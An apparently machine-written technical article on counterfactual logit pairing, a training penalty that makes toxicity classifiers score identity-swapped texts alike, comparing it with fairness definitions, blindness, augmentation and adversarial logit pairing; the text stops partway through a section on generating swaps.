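# Counterfactual logit pairing and individual fairness in text classifiers

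## The problem the method addresses and the two kinds of fairness involved

Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) trains a text classifier to give nearly the same output when one identity term (a word or phrase naming a social group) replaces another in a text, such as "straight" replacing "gay". During training, CLP copies each text that contains an identity term, replaces the term in the copy with a different one, and runs both versions through the classifier. The training loss includes a penalty that grows with the difference between the two raw scores.

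Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, introduced counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) for classifiers that flag toxic comments. Sahaj Garg, of Stanford University, did the work with five Google researchers during an internship at the company, and they presented it in 2019 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society. Google later added CLP to TensorFlow Model Remediation, its open-source toolkit for reducing bias in models. Radharapu (2023) announced the release in *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* and warned that CLP addresses one specific problem and is not a complete approach to fairness.

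"Fairness" has two meanings here. A classifier may be fair in that it gives similar texts similar scores, or in that it makes mistakes equally often on comments about different groups, and it can be fair in one sense but not the other. CLP trains for similar scores, so its effect on error rates has to be measured separately.

### From a comment to a decision

A toxicity classifier scores how likely a comment is to be toxic. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, define a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make a reader leave the discussion. They built their classifier at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, from 127,820 comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Garg and colleagues kept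 this definition and used a public set of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments.

Both teams trained convolutional neural networks, which pick up on short runs of words. The network's last step boils the whole comment down to a single number, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The sigmoid function then turns the logit z into a number p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Engineers treat p as the probability that the comment is toxic. Solving the formula for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1.39 to 0.8, and a logit of 3.89 to 0.98. The same change in the logit can change the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993.

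The classifier flags every comment that scores above a chosen threshold and passes the rest. Raising the threshold lets through more non-toxic comments but also more toxic ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of non-toxic comments that it passes. Garg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 when they measured these rates. Websites choose their own thresholds. For example, The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes a plugin that warns commenters and rejects anything above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting.

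That plugin takes its scores from the Perspective API, Jigsaw's free online scoring service. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. They also warn that a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such comments are toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, which no real comment section resembles. Researchers who used the service often chose a different threshold for each study and did not explain why.

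Removing comments is only one use of a toxicity score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists giving commenters feedback, helping moderators review comments and letting readers filter what they see. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool.

### Why a group's name raises the score

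Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced this to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Homosexual" appeared in 0.8% of the toxic comments and 0.2% overall, and "queer" in 0.3% and 0.06%. Other terms showed little or no imbalance. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of the toxic comments and 0.6% overall, and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

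In the test set that Dixon and colleagues held back from training, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had about the same share, raters had marked 0.096 × 3 / 0.5, or nearly six in ten, of the training comments containing "gay" as toxic. A classifier that used only the presence of the word would therefore do well on this data to give every such comment a toxicity score just above 0.5. It would classify most of these comments correctly but label every harmless one toxic.

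A network that reads the whole comment can in principle do better, since the surrounding words usually show whether the comment is toxic. But it learns to use them only if ignoring them raises its training loss. When few harmless examples contain "gay", a network can keep that loss low by increasing the logit whenever the word appears. Dixon and colleagues call the result unintended bias, meaning that the model performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others.

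Garg and colleagues gave five sentences that differ in a single word to their baseline, a network with no correction for this bias. The results show how large the bias can be. The logits below are calculated from the rounded probabilities.

| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | −0.94 |
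| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | −3.18 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | −3.89 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the first sentence, but at 0.4 it would flag the second as well. The sentences are about as harmless as anything one could say about these groups, yet their scores span almost the whole scale. The deployed service had a milder form of the same problem. Radharapu reports that Perspective scored "I am a lesbian" at 0.51 and "I am a man" at 0.2.

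How much harm this does depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe three cases. If the site deletes every comment above the threshold, people will find it harder to discuss subjects where the word "gay" comes up naturally. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner, which disadvantages everybody else. If the site reviews comments in order of score but publishes them in one batch, the bias may not harm commenters at all. They therefore distinguish "unintended bias" in a model from "unfairness" in how it is used.

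Their own remedy was to add 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they presumed to be non-toxic, to bring the share of toxic examples for each over-represented term back to the average. They then tested the retrained network on 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates such as "I am <IDENTITY>" and "I hate all <IDENTITY>". The summed distance between each term's false positive rate (the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier flags) and the overall rate fell by 29%. When they added the same number of article passages at random, the summed distance rose slightly, so the improvement came from the balancing rather than the extra text. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. However, most of the disparity remained, and the procedure does not directly require two versions of a sentence to get the same score.

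Language models have since taken over some of this work, and a few of them flag a lot of harmless content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on seven benchmarks, one of which includes harmless mentions of social groups. On average, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and Mistral-7B 40%, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures cover all kinds of benign content, so they do not isolate the effect of identity terms.

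### Similar texts, similar scores

Most writing on fairness in machine learning concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a university place. A comment classifier usually has no information about who wrote a comment or who will read it. Dixon et al. and Garg et al. therefore look at the content of the text, and define a "group" as the set of comments that contain a given identity term, whoever wrote them.

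Individual fairness is the requirement that similar cases be treated similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a precise form. Take a classifier M that assigns to each individual x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. Let d(x, y) be a measure of how different two individuals are for the task at hand, and let D be a measure of how different two distributions are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair x and y,

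D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

In other words, the outputs may differ by no more than the inputs do. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With only two outcomes, flag and pass, one natural choice of D is the difference between the two probabilities of being flagged. For example, if two comments lie 0.05 apart and the classifier flags one with probability 0.30, it must flag the other with a probability between 0.25 and 0.35.

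A classifier that gives every comment the same score always meets the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the smallest loss among those that meet it. The hard part is choosing d, because somebody has to decide how far apart any two comments are, and data about past decisions cannot settle that. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They concede that justifying access to such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

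Counterfactual fairness gets around part of this difficulty by comparing each case with an altered version of itself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if its distribution would have been the same had the individual's protected attribute (race, say) been different. Writing A for the attribute, X for the other observed features, U for unobserved background factors and Ŷ for the prediction, they require that

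P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. To compute the right-hand side one needs a causal model, a set of equations saying which variables produce which. One first infers the background factors from what one has observed, then sets the attribute to its new value, and finally recalculates everything that depends on it.

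The recalculation distinguishes this idea from simply ignoring the attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even though it never looks at race. A pair of sentences from Garg and colleagues, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", can serve as an example from moderation. If the first comment had been about Jews, its last word would have been different too, and a counterfactually fair classifier would give both comments the same verdict. The definition requires a causal model, but nobody has a good one of how people write comments, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a causal model's equations is a strong assumption.

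Garg and colleagues settle for something much simpler. They change the identity term and leave every other word alone. Let f(x) be the classifier's probability for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of swapped texts that one can make from x. The classifier is counterfactually fair, up to a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

The baseline's scores for "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" differ by 0.96, so it fails the definition for any tolerance ε below 0.96. With ε = 0.05, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are acceptable, even though a threshold of 0.5 would flag only one of the texts. A comment without any listed identity term has no swapped versions, so the definition doesn't constrain its score.

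This requirement is also much narrower than the one Dwork and colleagues propose, since it compares each text only with its own swapped versions and not with the many other texts a reader might find similar. And some swapped pairs should get different scores, because "That's so gay" is an insult on many forums and "That's so straight" is not.

### Equal error rates

Group fairness takes a different starting point. It compares statistics across whole groups and never looks at pairs of texts. The version that matters for CLP is equality of odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define as follows: given the true outcome Y, the prediction Ŷ must be independent of the group A. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, this means

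Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 1, the equation means that the two groups have the same TPR, and when y = 0, that they have the same TNR. A filter that passes 95% of the non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 80% of those that mention Muslims violates equality of odds, regardless of how it would score each comment with the other group's name in it.

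Hardt and colleagues present it as an advantage that their criterion needs no measure of similarity. One can check it using only the group, the true label and the prediction for each comment. A perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it, so the criterion does not penalise accuracy. But because the check does not use the text of a comment, it cannot show whether a classifier flagged the comment because of the word "gay" or because of the abuse around it.

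It also depends heavily on the labels. Error rates are meaningful only if the raters were right about which comments are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found a mismatch between Perspective's public definition of toxicity and the instructions given to the raters who labeled its training data. The public definition covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

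## What the penalty optimises

CLP uses the raters' labels in only one of the two terms that it minimises. Garg and colleagues give the full objective as

Σₓ J(f(x), y) + λ Σₓ E |g(x) − g(x′)|

Both sums run over the training texts x. E is the unweighted average over the swapped texts x′ in Φ(x).

The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss. The label y is 1 if the raters judged the text toxic and 0 if they did not. The classifier's logit g(x) corresponds to f(x), the probability that the text is toxic. The loss J is the cross-entropy, which equals −ln f(x) for a toxic text and −ln(1 − f(x)) for a non-toxic one. It is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

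The right-hand term is the pairing penalty. For each text, it averages the absolute difference between the text's logit and the logits of its swapped versions. A text without a listed identity term adds nothing to the penalty. The weight λ scales the penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

Garg and colleagues trained with 35 identity terms, so a comment that contains one of them has 34 swapped versions. Scoring all 34 at every step would make training many times slower, so they drew one at random. The expected value of the sampled difference is the average in the formula, and the random errors largely cancel out over many texts.

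The penalty uses the swapped text, x′, but needs no label for it. Someone has to judge only whether x′ deserves the same score as x, not whether it is toxic. The penalty doesn't need a label for x either, which Radharapu lists as an advantage because developers can apply it to comments that nobody has rated. However, the penalty is the same whichever of the two scores is wrong.

### One pair worked through

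Suppose the training data contain "Some people are gay" with the label non-toxic. The baseline gives it a toxicity score of 0.98 and gives the swapped version, "Some people are straight", 0.02, so the logits are about +3.89 and −3.89. The cross-entropy on the original sentence is −ln(1 − 0.98) = 3.91, and the penalty is 7.78λ. Lowering the logit of the "gay" sentence reduces both the cross-entropy and the penalty, so here the penalty only strengthens the training signal from the label.

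When "Some people are straight" is the original, the baseline already scores it correctly, so its cross-entropy is only 0.02, but the penalty is still 7.78λ. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the swapped text's logit or raising the original's, and in practice it does some of each. When Garg and colleagues trained with λ = 5, both sentences ended up with a score of 0.14, which gives a non-toxic sentence a cross-entropy of 0.15. The cross-entropy of the "gay" sentence therefore fell from 3.91 to 0.15, while that of the "straight" sentence rose from 0.02 to 0.15.

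### Why the penalty compares logits

The penalty applies to logits, although readers and moderators see probabilities and Garg and colleagues measure success by the pair gap, the average absolute difference in probability between texts and their swapped versions. Logits can differ widely even when probabilities are close. Scores of 0.98 and 0.999, for example, differ by only 0.019 in probability but by about 3.0 in logit.

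The penalty compares logits rather than probabilities, which affects how strongly it corrects the network. Training adjusts the network in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if a logit moved slightly. The slope of the sigmoid at probability p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 at p = 0.98 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. If the penalty compared probabilities, its gradient on each logit would be multiplied by this slope, so scores closest to 0 or 1 would get the weakest correction. A penalty on the logit difference has a gradient of size λ at any score.

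A small logit difference also guarantees a small difference in probability. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so two probabilities differ by at most a quarter of the difference between their logits. If the average logit difference is 0.04, the pair gap cannot exceed 0.01.

A large change in the logit can correspond to a negligible change in the score, which makes the penalty somewhat wasteful. A swap that moves a score from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes the logit by 2.3, although no site would treat the two comments differently. Moving a score from 0.4 to 0.6 flips the decision at a threshold of 0.5 but changes the logit by only 0.81, so the method penalises the harmless swap nearly three times as much as the harmful one.

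### How large the weight has to be

The label and the penalty conflict when the raters marked a text toxic and its swapped version has a low score. A toy model shows which of them wins. Assume that training can set the logit of every text independently, which is not true of a real network. Let the toxic text have logit z, and suppose that other training texts hold the logit of its swapped version at a lower value c. The loss for z above c is

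−ln σ(z) + λ(z − c)

and its derivative with respect to z is

−(1 − σ(z)) + λ

The cross-entropy term in the derivative, −(1 − σ(z)), lies between −1 and 0, so if λ is 1 or more, the derivative is positive for every z above c. Lowering z then reduces the loss, and z falls until it reaches c and the gap is zero.

If λ is below 1, z stops falling once σ(z) = 1 − λ, unless it reaches c first. The toxic text keeps a score of 0.95 with λ = 0.05 and 0.5 with λ = 0.5. If the swapped version has a score of 0.02, the gap closes completely at λ = 0.98. If the penalty were on probabilities instead, the derivative of the loss with respect to z at λ = 1 would be −(1 − σ(z))², which is never positive, so the score of the toxic text would not fall at all.

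Closing the gap usually takes much less than λ = 1, because the penalty can change the scores of both texts. For example, a sentence might occur many times in the training data, half the time with "gay" and half the time with "straight", with raters marking 60% of the "gay" copies and 10% of the "straight" copies as toxic. The toy model has one logit for each version. Without a penalty, it learns scores of 0.60 and 0.10. The penalty lowers the higher score by 2λ and raises the lower one by 2λ (the factor is 2 because each logit appears in the penalties of both versions). At λ = 0.05, the scores are 0.50 and 0.20. At λ = 0.125, they meet at 0.35, the share of all copies that raters marked toxic, and increasing λ further has no effect.

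These thresholds apply only to the toy case. A real network computes every logit from the same weights, so changing one score changes thousands of others. The identity term may also carry information that the network cannot replace. Still, the networks Garg and colleagues trained reached a gap near zero at λ = 1.

### Other distances

Some later papers keep the structure of the objective but square the difference between the logits. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) does this, as does *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to photographs of faces. The Google library that Radharapu describes uses the mean squared difference and a default weight of 1.0.

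Squaring the logit gap strengthens the penalty's gradient for large gaps and weakens it for small ones. For the pair with logits of ±3.89, the penalty rises from 7.78λ to 60.5λ, and its gradient from λ to 15.6λ. But the gradient shrinks with the gap, so it becomes too weak to close the gap completely. In the toy case with 60% and 10%, a squared penalty with λ = 1 leaves scores of 0.357 and 0.343, whereas the absolute penalty makes them exactly equal.

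*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) uses the Euclidean norm, which for a single logit is the absolute value. If a classifier has a separate logit for each class, the norm also penalises a shift that raises all of them equally, even though this doesn't change the probabilities.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) keeps the absolute difference but sums it over all the swapped versions of a text instead of averaging. For a text with 34 swapped versions, λ = 1 in that formula is equivalent to λ = 34 in Garg and colleagues' formula. A weight that works in one paper may therefore be far too large or too small in another.

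Pfohl and colleagues make a bigger change. They predict whether a patient will die in hospital or have a long stay, and the swapped version is the same patient with, for example, a different race or sex. Because the swapped patient might have had a different outcome, they use a generative model to produce an outcome as well as a medical record for that patient. They then add a third term to the objective, the cross-entropy of the prediction for the swapped patient, and apply the pairing penalty only where the two outcomes agree.

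*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the same aim to language models. Because their answers are open-ended text, the paper requires similar behaviour instead of identical output, and uses the scores of a reward model (a model that rates the quality of an answer) as a proxy for behaviour.

### What the penalty removes

A classifier's logit combines evidence from the identity term with evidence from the rest of the comment. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the logit is the sum of these two parts. The paper studies "shortcuts", features that correlate with the label in the training data but may not do so later. Identity terms in toxic comments fit that description, although the paper's experiments concern other tasks.

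Applied to comments, the assumptions are as follows. The label affects the text only through its content, meaning everything except the identity term. Among toxic comments the content is statistically independent of the identity term, and the same holds among non-toxic comments. A swap changes the term and nothing else. And the classifier has learned the true probabilities in its training data. Then the logit of a text with identity term s is

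logit = c + b(s), where b(s) = ln [ P(s | toxic) / P(s | non-toxic) ]

Here c is the logit of the probability that a text with this content is toxic, whichever identity term it contains. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a comment is toxic, given its content and its term, equal the odds given the content alone multiplied by the ratio of the term's frequency in toxic comments to its frequency in non-toxic comments. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

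As an invented example, suppose "gay" occurs in 3% of toxic and 0.5% of non-toxic comments, so b("gay") = ln 6 = 1.79. If "straight" occurs in 0.5% of toxic and 1% of non-toxic comments, b("straight") = ln 0.5 = −0.69. The classifier then gives a comment with fairly harmless content (c = −2) a score of 0.45 if it contains "gay" and 0.06 if it contains "straight" instead.

Subtracting one logit from the other cancels c. The penalty for this pair is λ × (1.79 − (−0.69)) = 2.48λ, whatever the other words are. In this idealised setting, the penalty therefore acts only on the contribution of the identity terms.

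The penalty makes the values of b equal for terms that are swapped with each other, but it does not set that contribution to zero. The cross-entropy determines the common value. "Gay" or "straight" occurs in 3.5% of toxic comments and 1.5% of non-toxic ones, so if these are the only listed terms, the best common value is ln(3.5/1.5) = 0.85. Both versions of the comment then score 0.24. A comment with the same content but no identity term scores lower, because no swap links it to the others.

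Pairing each comment with a version that omits the term would remove the rest. The example in Radharapu's announcement does this by changing "I'm a gay person" to "I'm a person". The table shows the scores for the invented comment.

| Treatment of the identity terms | Score with "gay" | Score with "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Large penalty, terms swapped for each other | 0.24 | 0.24 |
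| Large penalty, terms also removed | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The assumption that the classifier outputs the true probabilities probably fails for the baseline of Garg and colleagues. The word counts that Dixon and colleagues published for "gay" imply a b of about 2.5, if their training and test comments had the same share of toxic ones. The baseline's scores for the two sentences differ by 7.78 in log-odds, a factor of about 2,400 in the odds. For word frequencies alone to produce that difference, "straight" would have to be nearly 200 times as common in non-toxic comments as in toxic ones. That is hard to believe, so the network had probably learned a much stronger association than its data justified.

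The assumptions also leave out comments such as "That's so gay", where the identity term itself makes the comment an insult. In these comments, b(s) partly measures real evidence of toxicity, which the penalty removes along with the rest.

Matton and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged instead of training it with a penalty. At test time, they score every swapped version of a text and average the results. All versions of a text then get the same score because the average covers the same set. Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights preserve the ranking of texts by content, since each probability in the average rises with c. But the averaged probabilities can be too high or too low. In the invented example, the average of 0.45 and 0.06 is 0.26, while the content alone warrants 0.12.

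They tested this by having language models classify short biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, and the test data reversed these proportions. The models ranked a random paralegal above a random attorney only 27% of the time without averaging, but 91% of the time with equal-weight averaging, close to the 94% for models fine-tuned on balanced data. Averaging requires a separate run of the model for every version of every text, which could take a lot of computation for a comment filter with dozens of identity terms.

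### What a low penalty does not guarantee

Counterfactual fairness, as Garg and colleagues define it, limits the difference in score for every pair of texts. The penalty is an average over pairs, so it can be small even when one pair differs greatly. Suppose 99 pairs have identical logits and one pair has logits of −2 and 2, which correspond to scores of 0.12 and 0.88. The average logit difference is 0.04. A classifier whose logits differ by 0.04 on all 100 pairs has the same absolute penalty, but no swap moves its scores by more than 0.01. A squared penalty is 100 times as large for the classifier with the single bad pair, but it is also an average and sets no limit on the worst case.

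Drawing one swapped text at a time makes rare failures easier to miss. Garg and colleagues trained for five passes through the data. Even with a new draw in each pass, there is only about a 14% chance that training ever compares a comment with a particular one of its 34 swapped versions. The network therefore has to apply what it learns about a term from other comments. That should work when the term raises the logit by a similar amount everywhere, and less well when the effect depends on the surrounding words.

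The penalty also does not measure accuracy. A classifier that gives every comment the same score has a penalty of zero, so its total loss is just its cross-entropy. If one comment in ten is toxic, the best constant score is 0.1, with an average cross-entropy of 0.33. To achieve a lower total loss, a useful classifier must reduce the cross-entropy by more than its penalty adds. Comments without identity terms make this easier, because they add no penalty and the network can still lower its cross-entropy on them by distinguishing toxic from non-toxic text.

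The network can also reduce the penalty in less extreme ways without treating the terms more alike. If it halves all of its logits, the penalty halves too. The ranking of comments and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but scores of 0.98 and 0.02 become 0.875 and 0.125. Cross-entropy discourages this whenever the confident scores were justified, but part of a fall in the penalty may still come from all scores moving closer to 0.5.

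### Blindness and counterfactual augmentation

Garg and colleagues compare CLP with two simpler methods that leave the loss function alone and change the text that the network sees.

Blindness replaces every listed identity term with the same neutral token, so the classifier can tell that a comment names a group but not which one. The replacement has to happen in training and whenever the classifier scores a new comment. Two texts that differ only in a listed term become identical before they reach the network, so they get the same score whatever the network has learned. This method has no penalty weight to choose.

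Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, blindness and a heavily weighted penalty have the same best solution. Blindness replaces every listed term with the same neutral token, so the token's contribution is the pooled value, 0.85 in the invented example. In the trained networks, however, the two methods gave different scores. Blindness gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both, whereas CLP with λ = 5 gave both 0.14. Garg and colleagues report that the CLP model learned a weaker association between identity terms and toxicity, but the idealised account doesn't explain why.

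Blindness also fails for any term missing from the list. Garg and colleagues held back "Christian", among other terms, from training, and the blind model gave "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.16 but gave 0.61 to the same sentence about Jews or Muslims. Blindness is also not enough when sentences about two groups differ in more than one word. After the replacement, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ in their last word, and a network can use that word to treat them differently. CLP can use any pair of texts that someone can produce, including pairs that differ in several words. It can also leave out pairs that should get different scores, whereas blindness makes every listed term equivalent in every comment.

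Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of texts with the identity terms swapped to the training data and gives each copy the label of its original. For example, "Some people are straight" and "Some people are gay" get the same label. This weakens the link between each term and toxicity, but the cross-entropy loss scores each text against the label separately, so it does not directly penalise any remaining difference between the two predictions.

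Adding a few copies may not be enough to break the link. Suppose again that "gay" occurs in 3% of toxic and 0.5% of non-toxic comments, and that each of 34 other terms occurs in 0.5% of toxic and 1% of non-toxic comments. The value of b for "gay" is then 2.48 above that of any other term. If every comment gets one copy with a randomly chosen replacement, the difference falls only to 1.46, because the originals are still in the data. Removing the difference would take all 34 copies of every comment, which would make this part of the training data 35 times as large. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, augmentation lowered the score of the "gay" sentence only to 0.82 and raised that of the "straight" sentence to 0.11.

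Theory supports using a penalty instead. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) compare training on altered copies with penalising the difference between the outputs for the original and the copy. They prove that the penalty uses data more efficiently in linear regression, and their analysis also favours it when some alterations change the correct label. Their experiments use images and general-purpose alterations, so they are better evidence for the general principle than for how well the penalty works with identity terms.

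Jung and colleagues studied a closer case with face classifiers. They used an image editor to change the sex-related features of each face and counted how often the predicted label (blond hair in one dataset, smiling in the other) changed. With ordinary training, the rates were 10.3% for blond hair and 18.1% for smiling. Augmentation with edited images lowered them to 4.7% and 12.2%, and a squared pairing penalty lowered them to 2.5% and 9.2%. Accuracy with the penalty was 1.3 percentage points lower than with augmentation on the first dataset and 0.6 points lower on the second.

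### Adversarial logit pairing

Garg and colleagues took the penalty from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to protect image classifiers. The usual defence, adversarial training, is a form of augmentation that trains the network on altered images with the correct label. They noted that this doesn't tell the network that an altered image resembles its original more than it resembles any other image of the same class. So they added a penalty of λ times the average distance between the logits of each image and its altered version. They used an L² loss and suggested the absolute difference, which Garg and colleagues later chose, as an alternative.

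Kannan and colleagues reported that adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 3.9% to 27.9% against an attacker who knew everything about the network. Four months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained this way and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the method may provide some protection, but much less than first reported.

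The abbreviation CLP can be confusing because Kannan and colleagues use it for "clean logit pairing", which penalises differences between the logits of randomly chosen, unaltered images, usually from different classes. They included it as a control and were surprised that it seemed to help. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, and a direct penalty on logit size did even better on a dataset of handwritten digits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial logit pairing also partly limits the size of the logits. However, Mosbach and colleagues showed that clean logit pairing and the direct penalty only made successful alterations harder for the usual search to find, without making the network more robust.

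Those failures only partly carry over to identity terms. An image has too many possible alterations to test them all, so a defence can look strong until someone uses a better search method. A comment containing one of 35 listed terms has 34 swapped versions, and a tester can score all of them.

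## Producing the identity-swapped texts

Developers usually make the swapped versions by search and replace, using a list of identity terms. CLP trains the classifier to give both texts in every pair the same score, so a faulty substitution can make the classifier less accurate.

### Choosing the terms

Garg and colleagues took their list of 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues. The list has 47 single words and three two-word terms. Garg and colleagues randomly split the single words into 35 for training and 12 for testing whether the effect carries over to terms that training never swapped. They also put the two-word terms in the test, because blindness cannot handle them in training. A single word in a test comment could be replaced with a two-word term, but not the other way round.

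A list of 50 identity terms leaves out many others. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* uses WordNet, a database of related words, to extend the list to 77. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, collected 222 words for nationalities alone. But published lists often contain odd choices. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, criticise lists that count "nurse" as a female term or include "cow" and "bull" as a gender pair. TensorFlow's tutorial for the CLP library lists 50 gender terms, including "women" but not "men" and "grandson" but not "granddaughter". It also includes "king" and "lord", which have little to do with gender in many comments. The tutorial's rule of listing only non-pejorative terms is useful, because a slur should affect the score.

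The search finds only the forms on the list. If a program matches whole words and the list has "Christian" but not "Christians", a comment about Christians gets no swapped version.

Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, automatically extended a list of ten pairs such as "man" and "woman". They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words from similar contexts lie close together. For each pair, they took the ten nearest words to each term, formed all 100 combinations, and kept those whose words shared enough near neighbours. The added pairs include "father" and "mother", but also "guy" and "wife", and "boy" and "person". With logit pairing on swapped and masked texts, the pair gap fell from 0.0084 to 0.0057 using the ten original pairs and to 0.0008 using the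 extended list. However, they measured the gap with swaps from the extended list, which favours the classifier trained on it.

### Generating the swaps

Let A be the list of terms, and let a and a′ be two different terms on it. Garg and colleagues define a generator Φ_{a,a′} that replaces every a in a text x with a′ and every a′ with a. If x contains neither term, the result is the empty set. The full set of swapped texts combines the results for all pairs:

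Φ_A(x) = ⋃_{a ≠ a′ ∈ A} Φ_{a,a′}(x)

Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues illustrate this in *Replication of “Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness”* with a list of four terms: "straight", "gay", "black" and "Christian". "Some people are straight" has three swapped versions, one for each of the other terms. "Some gay people are black", which contains two of the terms, has five: one swaps the two terms, two replace only "gay", and two replace only "black". With 35 terms on the list, a text containing two of them has 67 swapped versions, 66 of which change only one of the two terms.

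Garg and colleagues used this generator only to measure the pair gap. In training, they replaced each identity term in a text with a randomly chosen other one. They don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that training draws only one swapped version per text. If they had drawn that version from the 67, one of the two terms would nearly always have stayed the same, and the penalty would not have affected that term's influence on the score. Random replacement changes both terms every time. Exchanging one pair is better for measurement because a tester can list every swapped version and knows which terms caused a change in the score.

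Random replacement produces less coherent texts. If each occurrence gets its own replacement, a comment that mentions a Muslim family twice may mention a Jewish family in one sentence and an American family in the next.

### Where substitution goes wrong

Many identity terms have other meanings. A program that replaces "white" with "black" turns the White House into the Black House, and Zeng and colleagues mention a "black car" that became a "transgender car". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* leaves fixed phrases such as "White House", "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged. Its program also replaces only whole words and makes all replacements in a single pass, since changing "he" to "she" and then "she" to "he" would undo the swap. "Her" needs a special rule because it corresponds to "him" in some sentences and "his" in others.

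Matching parts of words causes cruder errors. TensorFlow's *Creating a custom Counterfactual Logit Pairing Dataset* warns that simple pattern matching can alter the wrong words. Its sample code replaces "man" with "woman" wherever the letters occur, which would turn "manager" into "womanager" and "woman" into "wowoman". In the output printed below the code, the original and swapped sentences are identical.

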